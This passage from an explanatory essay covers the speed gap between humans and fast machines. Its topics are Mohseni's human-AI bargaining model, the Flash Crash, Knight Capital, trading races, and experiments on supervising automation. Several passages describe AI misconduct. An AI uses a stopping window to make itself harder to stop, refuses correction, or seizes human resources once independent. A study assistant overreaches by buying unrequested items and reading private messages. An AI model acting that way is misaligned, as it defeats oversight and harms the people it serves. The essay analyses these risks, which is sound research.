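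- If 90% of each species is generous at the start, selfishness pays in both. The fast species becomes selfish first, and the slow one does best to stay generous. The fast species ends up with the larger share.

Like the port manager, the slow species wins in the first case because the other side adapts to a position that isn't moving. Gao and colleagues found that adding a reward system to such a model could turn a Red Queen effect into a Red King effect or the reverse. Differences between the species in their payoffs or numbers of partners could do the same. *The extended phenotypes of marine symbioses*, which applies the Red King idea to corals, notes that one coral colony deals with many separate algal cells, so the two-party model may need changes for corals.

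The comparison with fast and slow minds is loose, because evolving quickly is different from thinking quickly. A fast negotiator, unlike a species, could foresee that giving way now will make the other side greedier later. The effect is more relevant to software that learns only by adjusting to its counterpart's current behavior, including some pricing programs. Even there, whether the slow side gains depends on where the two sides start.

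### How speed enters a model of humans and AI

All these models assume that both sides can gain from a deal, and they describe how the sides divide that gain. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks the broader question of whether an agreement between humans and AI systems would leave humans better off than before AI. The model treats all humans as one party and all AI systems as another. The two parties divide one unit of resources, and humans get a share x.

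The human payoff is 1 − e^(−s·x), where x is the share of resources humans hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans hold everything (x = 1) and s = 1, so their payoff is about 0.63. AI raises s, so a smaller share, which Mohseni calls x_h, is enough to make humans as well off as they were. At s = 10, x_h is 0.1, because a tenth of the resources at ten times the productivity gives the same payoff.

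Three other quantities describe the relationship:

- θ is the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without human help. At θ = 0 it can do nothing alone, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need people.
- The disagreement point is what each side gets if bargaining fails. For humans it may be less than they had before AI, because they could lose a fight or lose land and energy to a competitor.
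- p is the AI's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. It covers advantages that the disagreement point leaves out, such as patience, commitment and speed of action.

In the simplest case, the AI doesn't care about humans and loses nothing from conflict. It will give up at most 1 − θ of the resources, since that is all it gains from human help. A deal that benefits both sides is possible only if 1 − θ is larger than both x_h and the minimum share that keeps human workers and institutions functioning. If θ = 0.5, x_h = 0.1 and the minimum is 0.05, any human share between 0.1 and 0.5 leaves both better off. Speed has no effect on this range, because p does not appear in the condition.

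Speed affects where in the range the parties end up and whether they stay inside it. A very strong AI bargainer leaves humans only what they would get if bargaining failed or what they need to keep working, whichever is larger. If conflict would halve the payoff of 0.63 that humans had before AI, failure would leave them with 0.32. The minimum share that keeps them working, 0.05, gives them 1 − e^(−0.5), or 0.39. They therefore accept a peaceful deal worth 0.39, which is better for them than conflict but worse than if the AI had never existed.

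Mohseni doesn't connect p to a speed factor, but the alternating-offers model provides a way to do it. When replies come quickly, its outcome matches that of Mohseni's bargaining rule if each side's power is proportional to 1/(r·D). If both sides discount by the calendar at the same rate and differ only in speed, then p = k/(k + 1). With θ = 0.5 and the other numbers as before, the results are:

| Speed factor | AI's bargaining power | Human share | Human payoff (0.63 before AI) |
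|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.5 | 18% | 0.84 |
| k = 4.7 | 0.82 | 10% | 0.63 |
| k = 10 | 0.91 | 7% | 0.52 |
| k = 35 or more | 0.97 or more | 5% | 0.39 |

In this example, humans lose everything they had gained from AI by the time it is about five times faster than they are. Nothing changes beyond a speed factor of k = 35, because the AI still needs the people it is paying. If the AI discounts by subjective time instead, p stays at 0.5 and humans get 0.84 at every speed. The thresholds depend on the chosen numbers, and the calculation assumes that speed is the AI's only bargaining advantage.

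The disagreement point limits how much humans can lose to a faster AI. If conflict would reduce their earlier payoff by a fifth rather than by half, they get at least 0.51 however fast the AI is. If conflict would not reduce it at all, they get at least 0.63. People worried about a fast counterpart could therefore gain more from making themselves harder to harm than from trying to negotiate faster.

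Mohseni also solved the model for more than 16,000 combinations of its parameters. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62% of them, but humans ended up better off without relying on the AI's goodwill in only 37%. The difference comes from bargaining power. These percentages depend on the range of values Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities, but they show that the parties don't always reach a mutually beneficial deal when one is possible.

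### What happens when the AI stops needing people

Once θ reaches 1, an AI that doesn't care about humans gains nothing from trading with them, at any speed. Humans then keep their earlier standard of living through bargaining only if they can do more damage to the AI than the share of its potential output they need. If that share, x_h, is 0.1, they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. If the AI becomes ten times as productive and the damage they can do stays the same, that damage becomes a tenth as large relative to the AI's output.

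Speed can weaken the threats people make against an AI. Threatening to cut off a data centre's electricity gives people little leverage if the system can move its work elsewhere before anyone reaches the switch. But speed doesn't make an AI independent, because it would still need people until machines could do the remaining human work, including building and powering computers.

If several AI systems need the same human partners, competition between the systems may raise the human share to as much as 1 − θ, which is 0.8 at θ = 0.2 and zero at θ = 1. Competition among people weakens their position. If any of several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, each gets only what it would have had without a deal. For example, workers at the only factory that makes an essential part have a strong bargaining position, but they would lose it if nine other factories made the same part, unless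 the workers at all ten negotiated together.

Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI systems will become more independent and better at bargaining as they become more capable. The model also treats AI systems as having one set of preferences, though they may compete with one another or serve different people. Matching or exceeding what people had before AI is a modest standard. An AI economy a thousand times richer that left humans only slightly better off would meet it, even if most people considered the division unfair.

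### Trade, law and indifference

Others expect humans to do better than this, and Mohseni summarises several of their arguments. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property. By Mohseni's account, they reason that such rights would let humans and AI systems trade repeatedly to their mutual benefit, giving each a reason not to attack the other. The argument applies only if the AI systems want something people can supply or would run a risk by attacking. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which may want nothing people can supply and run no risk by attacking.

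Repeated trade also depends on how much each side values the future. Suppose trading with humans gives an AI system one unit of gain a month, and seizing what it wants would end the trade. If the system discounts future gains at 5% per calendar year, all future trade is worth about 240 units. If it discounts them at 5% per subjective year and thinks 1,000 times faster than humans (k = 1,000), next month is 83 subjective years away, and all future trade is worth less than 2% of a unit. Spreading the same gains continuously over each month would raise that to only about a quarter of a unit.

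An impatient AI would let humans take half the gain from a single bargain, but its impatience also gives it little reason to honour a long series of bargains. A patient AI has more reason to keep trading but can demand nearly all the gain. Legal rights don't remove this dilemma, though penalties for breaking contracts could make an impatient AI more likely to keep its agreements if courts imposed them quickly.

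Robin Hanson puts more weight on law than on trade. According to Mohseni, he argued in a 2009 essay that a law all parties accept matters most. Humans could then live on what they own, much as they do in his later book *The Age of Em*, and would need only property rights, not jobs or skill at bargaining. Many AI systems would presumably want secure property too, and a rule that let them rob humans might make them worry about being robbed next.

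That argument requires AI systems to keep using the same law as humans. A two-year lawsuit would last 2,000 subjective years at k = 1,000, so fast parties would have good reason to set up faster courts for disputes among themselves. They could then stop respecting human property without endangering their own. Mohseni objects that once humans have no leverage, the enforcer has to be either another AI, whose attitude to humans then matters, or a constraint built into the AI itself. This objection is strong if enforcement disappears all at once, but weaker if AI systems can't easily tell which laws they could drop without weakening the rest.

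Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees for cases where the AI can get what it wants without taking anything from people, because people then lose nothing when bargaining fails. Barnett's argument works best for AI systems that can fully satisfy their goals. As technology improves, providing for humans takes a smaller share of resources. At s = 100, they would need only 1% of all resources to live as well as before. But an AI with an open-ended goal would have a use for that 1% as well.

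Fast minds make such conflicts somewhat more likely because they need more computing power and electricity than slow ones. Mohseni adds that people may care about being able to correct the AI as well as about how much they can consume. An AI that leaves them well fed but refuses all correction would satisfy only their wish for consumption.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is gloomier. According to Mohseni, it argues that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human work and thought, and that automation removes this reason. For example, a government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies has less need to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. This change doesn't require an attack, and each step may look like an ordinary way to save money.

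Their argument assumes that institutions mostly look after the people they need. That is partly true, and Mohseni cites research which found that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. But many countries pay pensions to retired people, because they vote, have legal rights and have children who care about them. It is hard to judge whether such protections would last if nearly everyone had stopped working, since today's pensioners still rely on a working population that expects to grow old.

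This process could happen even if AI systems were no faster than people. A factory that replaces its workers with machines depends on people equally little whether the machines run at human speed or at k = 1,000. A speed gap could make the change happen sooner, because an organisation that waits for human decisions would have more to gain from removing them. People would then have less calendar time to use their remaining leverage.

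## Financial markets and automated pricing

Stock exchanges have one of the longest records of people working beside much faster machines. Computer programs have taken over most of the trading since the 1990s, but they still trade with people's money. Exchanges log every order, so researchers can measure some effects of the speed gap.

### From seconds to microseconds

In the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most transactions. A modern exchange is a computer system that keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. It processes incoming messages one at a time, and a trade occurs when a new order matches one on the list. Sandberg describes delays falling from seconds at the turn of the century to milliseconds by 2010. Firms now measure their races in microseconds and even nanoseconds, according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading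 "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021).

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell in huge numbers and rarely hold anything for long. Many act as middlemen, buying from someone who wants to sell now and reselling moments later. Some also profit from out-of-date prices. If the price of a contract on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago, offers to sell related funds at the old price are briefly too cheap, and the first program to reach them makes money. Everyone sees the same jump, so speed matters more than insight. Firms have therefore paid for microwave links and for space on the rooftops of exchanges. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) mentions a chip that prepares a trade in 740 nanoseconds. It could prepare more than 300,000 in a row in the quarter of a second a person needs to react.

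That ratio is not a speed factor (k), because the chip does almost none of a human trader's thinking. Very quick reactions also leave little time for checking. Sandberg gives an example from 2013, when the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the 1973 Yom Kippur War and oil prices jumped. Once the price was moving, even a trader who knew the alarm was false had reason to take it into account.

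### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual-fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500. Markets were already nervous about European government debt, and the value of offers to buy E-minis had fallen by 55% since the morning. The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US regulators of futures and shares. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces its summary, which gives this sequence:

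| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had built up about 3,300 contracts, sell 2,000 of them, and the price falls 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders pass contracts rapidly among themselves, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
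| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes, with prices rising rapidly |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Under this rule, heavy trading served as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But in the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. In response to that trading alone, the program would aim to sell another 2,400 contracts, when offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050.

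The end of the fall was too fast for people to stop. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, CME, described a drop of 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. But people had made the decisions that led up to it. In *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference* (Gensler, 2010), the chairman of the futures regulator said that the fund and its broker had chosen to automate the sale, to ignore price and time, and apparently to enter the whole order at once. When the same fund made a similar sale earlier, partly by hand, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with 20 minutes this time. The fund's staff had 13 minutes between the start of the sale and the pause, ample time to press a stop button. Slow human reactions therefore explain the last few seconds much better than they explain the whole crash.

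In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the E-mini trades of every account on that day and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. The middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund was selling. The rest had to go to investors willing to hold the contracts for longer, and finding those investors took time and lower prices. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by rushing to trade ahead of others.

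The five-second pause came from a safeguard against chains of automatic sell orders, in which each sale lowers the price enough to trigger the next. The safeguard paused E-mini trading when such a chain would have moved the price by more than six points. During the pause, traders could submit and cancel orders but no orders could be filled, and an auction then set a new starting price. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, so the pause probably helped mainly by letting offers to buy accumulate and programs adjust.

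Pauses at individual firms had a worse effect on the share market. Many firms' trading systems stopped automatically so that staff could assess the situation. The staff didn't know whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would cancel trades or whether some catastrophe had occurred. Many firms withdrew from the market. Others began trading by hand but could handle only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. With so few buyers and sellers left, some trades went through at one cent or $100,000 a share. Handing control back to people was prudent for each firm, but because so many did it at once, the market lost buyers when they were needed.

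### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, then one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, lost control of its software on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened, that server began running an old function that kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete. While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes.

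Knight's staff noticed the problem but did not understand it, even though the incident lasted 45 minutes, more than 10,000 times as long as a human reaction. The firm's systems had sent 97 automatic emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the incident, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers malfunction too. The speed of trading made this confusion very expensive but did not create it. A loss limit that cut off the firm's trading automatically would have saved most of the money without anyone having to find the cause.

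### Price jumps too brief for a human response

Both of these episodes lasted long enough for people to act, but Johnson and colleagues looked for events that were too short for that. They searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for cases in which a price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such events, at least a dozen per trading day across the market. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013) is a later version of this work.

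Johnson and colleagues took two benchmarks of human speed from other research. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities a person needs about a second to notice a danger and respond. Among events lasting longer than a second, the sizes of the price jumps followed a power law, a pattern common in financial data in which larger events are progressively rarer. The pattern broke down when the data included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or upward spikes shorter than about 950. The researchers interpreted this as a change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

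Their model explains why fast trading might produce more jumps. Each of N traders looks at the last m price movements, each up or down, and chooses among 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. The important quantity is

η = 2^(m+1) / N

Fast programs have to be simple, so m is small. With m = 3, there are only 16 strategies, so 1,000 traders are spread about 62 to a strategy, and η, the ratio of strategies to traders, is 0.016. Traders with the same strategy buy or sell together, which makes the price jump. With m = 12, there are 8,192 strategies, so few traders act alike and their orders mostly cancel out. Price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders when η is below 1, but only roughly with the square root of that number when η is above 1, so a hundred times as many traders then produce swings about ten times as large. The model also suggests that adding traders whose strategies oppose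 the popular ones should make the jumps about ten times smaller, though Johnson and colleagues did not test this in a real market.

A price jump that ends within a second can come from a single large order rather than from machines reacting to one another. Suppose the cheapest shares on offer cost $100, the next $100.30 and the next $101. An order large enough to use up all three offers moves the price by 1%, and the exchange's computer completes the purchases in milliseconds. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, cite an earlier finding that 60% of such events in 2007 and 2008 were each triggered by a single large order. Using the same definition on 100 heavily traded stocks, they counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines shares accounted for 444 of the 2021 events on one day of frantic buying that January.

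Henrichs and colleagues think the main cause is a temporary shortage of offers to buy or sell. The gap between buying and selling prices widened before a typical event, the largest jumps tended to involve little trading, and most events came just after the market opened or closed. This evidence weakens the claim that the jumps reveal a new kind of behaviour unique to machines. But the researchers did not have full order books and do not rule out other mechanisms, and fast programs may help cause the shortages by cancelling their offers. Nobody can step in during a jump that lasts 100 milliseconds, so people can only protect themselves beforehand, for example by setting the worst price they will accept.

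### What the races cost slower investors

Ordinary market data show only the winner of a race to trade at an old price, because a losing order leaves no trace in the order book. To see the losers too, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for nine weeks in 2015, including the exchange's replies to traders who were too late. They counted an event as a race when several participants tried to take or cancel the same offer at nearly the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

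The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message arrived slightly earlier, but small random delays inside the exchange put the winner's first. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

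Each race was worth only about £2 on average, but together they amounted to a tax of about half a basis point, or 0.005%, on other trading. That is 50 pence on a £10,000 purchase of shares, and £50,000 for a pension fund that trades £1 billion. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth around $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. They conclude that ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about this tax. Electronic trading also made markets cheaper to use overall, mostly in its early years, so slow investors have probably gained from it despite losing a little to the fastest machines.

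The direct losers are often slower professional firms, because the fastest traders take their offers before the firms can cancel them. A firm that responds in a millisecond loses to one that responds in ten microseconds, though both are far faster than any human.

Owners such as pension funds are much like the woman whose fund traded by software. Of the five tests of a meaningful actor, they clearly fail only the one for intervening in time. On 6 May 2010, however, many professionals also failed the test of understanding. Knight's shareholders also lost their leverage over the firm. They still had all their legal rights after the 45 minutes, but they soon had to give up most of their ownership to the investors who rescued the firm.

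### Online sellers who reprice at different speeds

Fast pricing programs can also affect people who don't compete with their owners, such as shoppers. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied the prices of allergy medicines at five large US online retailers. Two could change their prices hourly, one daily and two weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the hourly ones, and the weekly retailers about 30% more. The retailers also differ in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole price gap.

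Brown and MacKay's model shows how faster repricing can raise prices without any agreement between sellers. Suppose two shops sell packs of similar tablets and have no costs. Each sells 100 − 20p + 10p′ packs a day, where p is its own price in dollars and p′ is its rival's. If only one shop can respond to every price change, the slow shop knows that its rival will immediately match any cut with a cut of its own, so it has less to gain from cutting its price and sets a higher one. The fast shop then undercuts it, but still charges more than it would if both set their prices at the same moment.

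| | Both choose at once | One responds faster |
|---|---|---|
| Slow shop's price | $3.33 | $3.57 |
| Fast shop's price | $3.33 | $3.39 |
| Slow shop's daily profit | $222 | $223 |
| Fast shop's daily profit | $222 | $230 |

Customers pay higher prices, which benefit the fast shop most and the slow shop a little. In the bargaining models, the two sides divided a fixed gain, so a fast party's advantage came at the slow party's expense. Here the slow shop has no reason to complain, and a regulator looking for a secret agreement won't find one. Brown and MacKay estimated that this kind of competition raised average prices in the market they studied by about 5%.

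### Circuit breakers, speed bumps and batch auctions

Circuit breakers pause trading when prices move too far. The breakers covering the whole US market did not trigger in the Flash Crash because they required a 10% fall. Within weeks, regulators introduced a five-minute pause in trading for any large company's shares that moved 10% in five minutes. They later added price limits that block trades outside a moving range.

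These measures have a mixed record. On 24 August 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the shares they held, and the new rules did not adequately protect investors, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Trading was halted nearly 1,300 times that day, and pauses in some securities made it harder to value others. In January 2016, China introduced a breaker that closed its share markets for the day after a 7% fall. The breaker closed the markets twice in four days, probably in part because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, and the authorities suspended it. In March 2020, US breakers paused the whole market on four days. The pauses gave people time to think, but a pandemic was driving the decline, and prices kept falling for more than a week after the first pause.

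Sandberg warns that a breaker stops only events that someone described beforehand, and may give a false sense of security about the rest. A good trigger responds to every dangerous event and nothing else. Price and trading volume are easy to measure, but they can fail to show subtler changes, such as shares beginning to move together. The Knight case is an example, since the breakers then in use responded to the price of each stock, not the losses of each firm.

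A speed bump is a deliberate delay that an exchange adds to orders. The US exchange IEX sends orders through a coil of optical fibre that adds 350 microseconds, which gives it time to update certain prices before fast traders can exploit the old ones. The delay is about one seven-hundredth of a human reaction time, so it protects slower machines rather than people watching a screen. IEX handles only a few percent of US share trading.

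Batch auctions would remove more of the advantage of speed. The exchange collects orders for a short period and then matches them at a single price, instead of handling them one by one. If it does this every tenth of a second, a lead of ten microseconds matters only when the deadline falls within those ten microseconds, about once in 10,000 auctions. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash was in effect one long batch auction, since the exchange collected orders and then restarted trading at a single price. But few exchanges trade this way all day. Taiwan's matched orders every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading in 2020. Firms that profit from speed also have a strong incentive to oppose batch auctions.

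### AI agents as buyers and sellers

Language models are slower than trading chips but can negotiate over almost anything. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for businesses. The models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Newer models may do this less, and the result may not apply to human shoppers. It does show that a speed race can start because buyers don't compare offers, even when the purchase isn't urgent. A customer's agent could avoid this by collecting offers for a minute before comparing them, much as a batch auction does.

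In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated trading programs that learned by trial and error. The programs began to compete less aggressively and earned more than they would have in a competitive market, although they did not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate. Their speed played no special part, and slower programs could presumably learn the same behaviour over a longer period.

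### How far the comparison goes

Markets provide good evidence about response time but much weaker evidence about minds that are faster at every kind of thinking. A trading program does a narrow task and can't plan to replace its owner or find a new source of money. When it fails, its owner usually loses money too and wants to stop it. An AI system with broad abilities and goals that conflict with its owner's might use the 13 minutes that the mutual fund had, or the 45 that Knight had, to make itself harder to stop.

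The law can also hold the people behind trading programs responsible, even if slowly. In April 2015, nearly five years after the Flash Crash, US prosecutors brought 22 criminal counts against Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader they accused of using software to place deceptive E-mini orders shortly before the crash. They could bring the case without anyone having caught the orders as they happened, because the exchange had kept records and there was a person to charge.

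Exchanges can sometimes undo the damage as well, by cancelling trades. After trading closed on 6 May 2010, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Sales at half the earlier price still stood. After the Knight incident, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Cancelling was practical in 2010 partly because US share trades took three days to settle, which gave officials time to act before money and shares changed hands. Since 2024, such trades have settled in one day.

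## Experiments on people supervising faster systems

An incident like the one at Knight Capital doesn't show exactly how much of the trouble came from a lack of time and how much from confusion about the system. Experiments can vary such causes separately. People who supervise a fast system can fail for three reasons, which writers often merge:

- Too little time per decision: events settle the outcome before the person can work out what to do.
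- Too many decisions: the person could handle any one of them, but they arrive faster than anyone could deal with them all.
- Lost skill or attention: the person has enough time but isn't watching closely, trusts the machine too much or no longer knows the work well enough to judge it.

Only the lack of time per decision is strictly a problem of speed. Faster systems do produce more decisions, but ten agents working at human speed generate approval requests as often as one agent working ten times as fast (k = 10). A supervisor's attention and skill can fade even when the machine works at the supervisor's own pace.

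### How long drivers need to take back control

Some of the most extensive evidence comes from automated driving. In a typical experiment, a car drives itself while the driver reads or watches a video, then signals the driver to take over. The takeover time runs from that signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 520 cases, in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. In 2.72 seconds, a car at 120 kilometres an hour covers about 90 metres, and a system at k = 1,000 would do 45 minutes of thinking.

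A safe warning has to allow for drivers who need far longer than average to take over, and for the time drivers need to complete a manoeuvre after they begin it. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare, the recommended warnings range from 5 to 15 seconds, which on average leaves about six seconds after the driver starts to act. Longer warnings don't always help, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. Drivers also use up some of the extra time. When researchers in one experiment lengthened the warning from 3 to 11 seconds, the average takeover time rose from 2.07 to 3.47 seconds.

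Drivers can have too little time to take over when an automated system gives no warning. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people in a simulator faced a system that reached its limits in a curve, and none of them stayed in their lane. Moving their hands to the wheel added to their reaction times. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) found in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* that responses to steering failures depended on how severe the failure was and how much else the driver had to think about.

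Simulators may exaggerate or understate the problem. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported, although the drivers and situations probably also differed from those in simulator studies. A quick takeover can still be unsafe. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that safety also depends on how well the driver understands the situation.

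### The Volvo test

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers on what happens when drivers watch the road but leave the driving to the car. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) further analyses two of these experiments, in which 76 people supervised a car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle at up to 70 kilometres an hour. A safety driver in the back seat was secretly controlling the car. The vehicle in front then swerved aside to reveal a garbage bag or a car-shaped balloon about three seconds ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

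The researchers had told all the drivers that the system had limits and that they might have to intervene, and 60 of them had received classroom training. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The other 55 had the same three seconds and avoided it, so the time was usually sufficient. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but they were asked after the event, which may have affected their answers. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference.

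These crashes resemble automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite one's own evidence that it is wrong. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes another example, in which students in a simulated emergency followed a robot away from the fire exits.

Getting a supervisor to look at a problem may achieve little. Louw (2016) used fog on the screen and extra tasks to distract 75 drivers to different degrees. Differences in where the groups looked disappeared within a second of a request to pay attention, and the groups did not differ in how often they crashed. But *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that a driver who has lost track of the surroundings needs time to understand them again, and a sudden failure may not allow that time.

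### AI advice with a clock running

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues directly varied the time available. Online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by working through a set of rules. An AI system recommended the best medicine in about 60% of cases, a second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Some participants saw a clock with a recommended time of 60 seconds per alien, though they could take longer.

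In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the clock throughout or without it. A second-best answer counted as half correct.

| Condition | Clock? | Time per case | Accuracy | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | No | 86 seconds | 66% | |
| No advice | Yes | 44 seconds | 51% | |
| Advice shown at once | No | 76 seconds | 77% | 41% |
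| Advice shown at once | Yes | 41 seconds | 74% | 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | No | 79 seconds | 79% | 36% |
| Own answer first, then advice | Yes | 55 seconds | 76% | 44% |

Time pressure reduced accuracy by 15 percentage points for people without advice but by only 3 points for people who saw the system's advice immediately. Relying on the system was therefore a sensible way for them to save time. It is a much worse strategy for a supervisor whose main job is to catch the system's mistakes, because people under time pressure followed bad advice far more often.

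An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found no significant increase in reliance on bad advice under time pressure. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock, and those who had worked with it kept their faster pace after it was removed. Time pressure may therefore create habits that continue after the pressure ends.

Time pressure can reduce people's reliance on a machine. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, saw the AI's advice and then could revise their answer. Shortening the time for revision usually made them rely on the advice less. People in a hurry may stay with whichever answer came first, whether it was the machine's or their own.

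### When requests pile up

How many machines one person can supervise depends on how often each needs help and how long it can wait. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) considers a remote supervisor who helps self-driving cars merge onto highways. If every trip includes one merge and each merge takes 60 seconds, a car needs the supervisor for 5.55% of its trip. One person could then cover 18 cars, but only if each merge began exactly when the previous one ended.

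Real requests overlap. In a standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is

wait = s × u / (1 − u)

where s is the average time per request and u is the share of the supervisor's time that requests take up. With nine cars, u is 0.5 and a car waits one minute on average. With 16 cars, u is 0.89 and the wait is about eight minutes, far too long for a car approaching a junction. An excess of decisions has then become a lack of time.

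One person can more easily supervise several machines if the machines can wait safely for help. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that losses rose steeply below 0.6 remote drivers per truck. But with average waits of 10 to 15 minutes, trucks could still cover more than 95% of the planned distance in the usual time with only 0.45 drivers per truck.

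Experiments suggest that people may not notice when they have too much to supervise. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), adding four drones to an operator's group had no clear effect on accuracy. Adding eight reduced accuracy in every comparison, and removing eight improved it. Yet operators did not generally report a heavier workload when the number of drones rose. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), remote operators guiding vehicles past road works were more satisfied with two simultaneous requests than with one, though they were alert and rested.

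Better displays can raise the limit a little. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested a monitoring interface for people running several AI coding agents side by side. Participants used 3.25 agents on average, about one more than with the ordinary interface, and finished more of their six tasks. Their sense of control and their success at redirecting agents rose slightly, but these increases could easily be due to chance.

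### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent that asks for permission normally stops until it gets an answer, so if people still approve the wrong things, the agent's speed, in the strict sense, is not the cause.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of this overreach. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. In this group, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome, but 35% let the assistant read private messages.

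A second group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Control in advance requires people to commit to limits, and participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, perhaps because having set rules made them feel safer.

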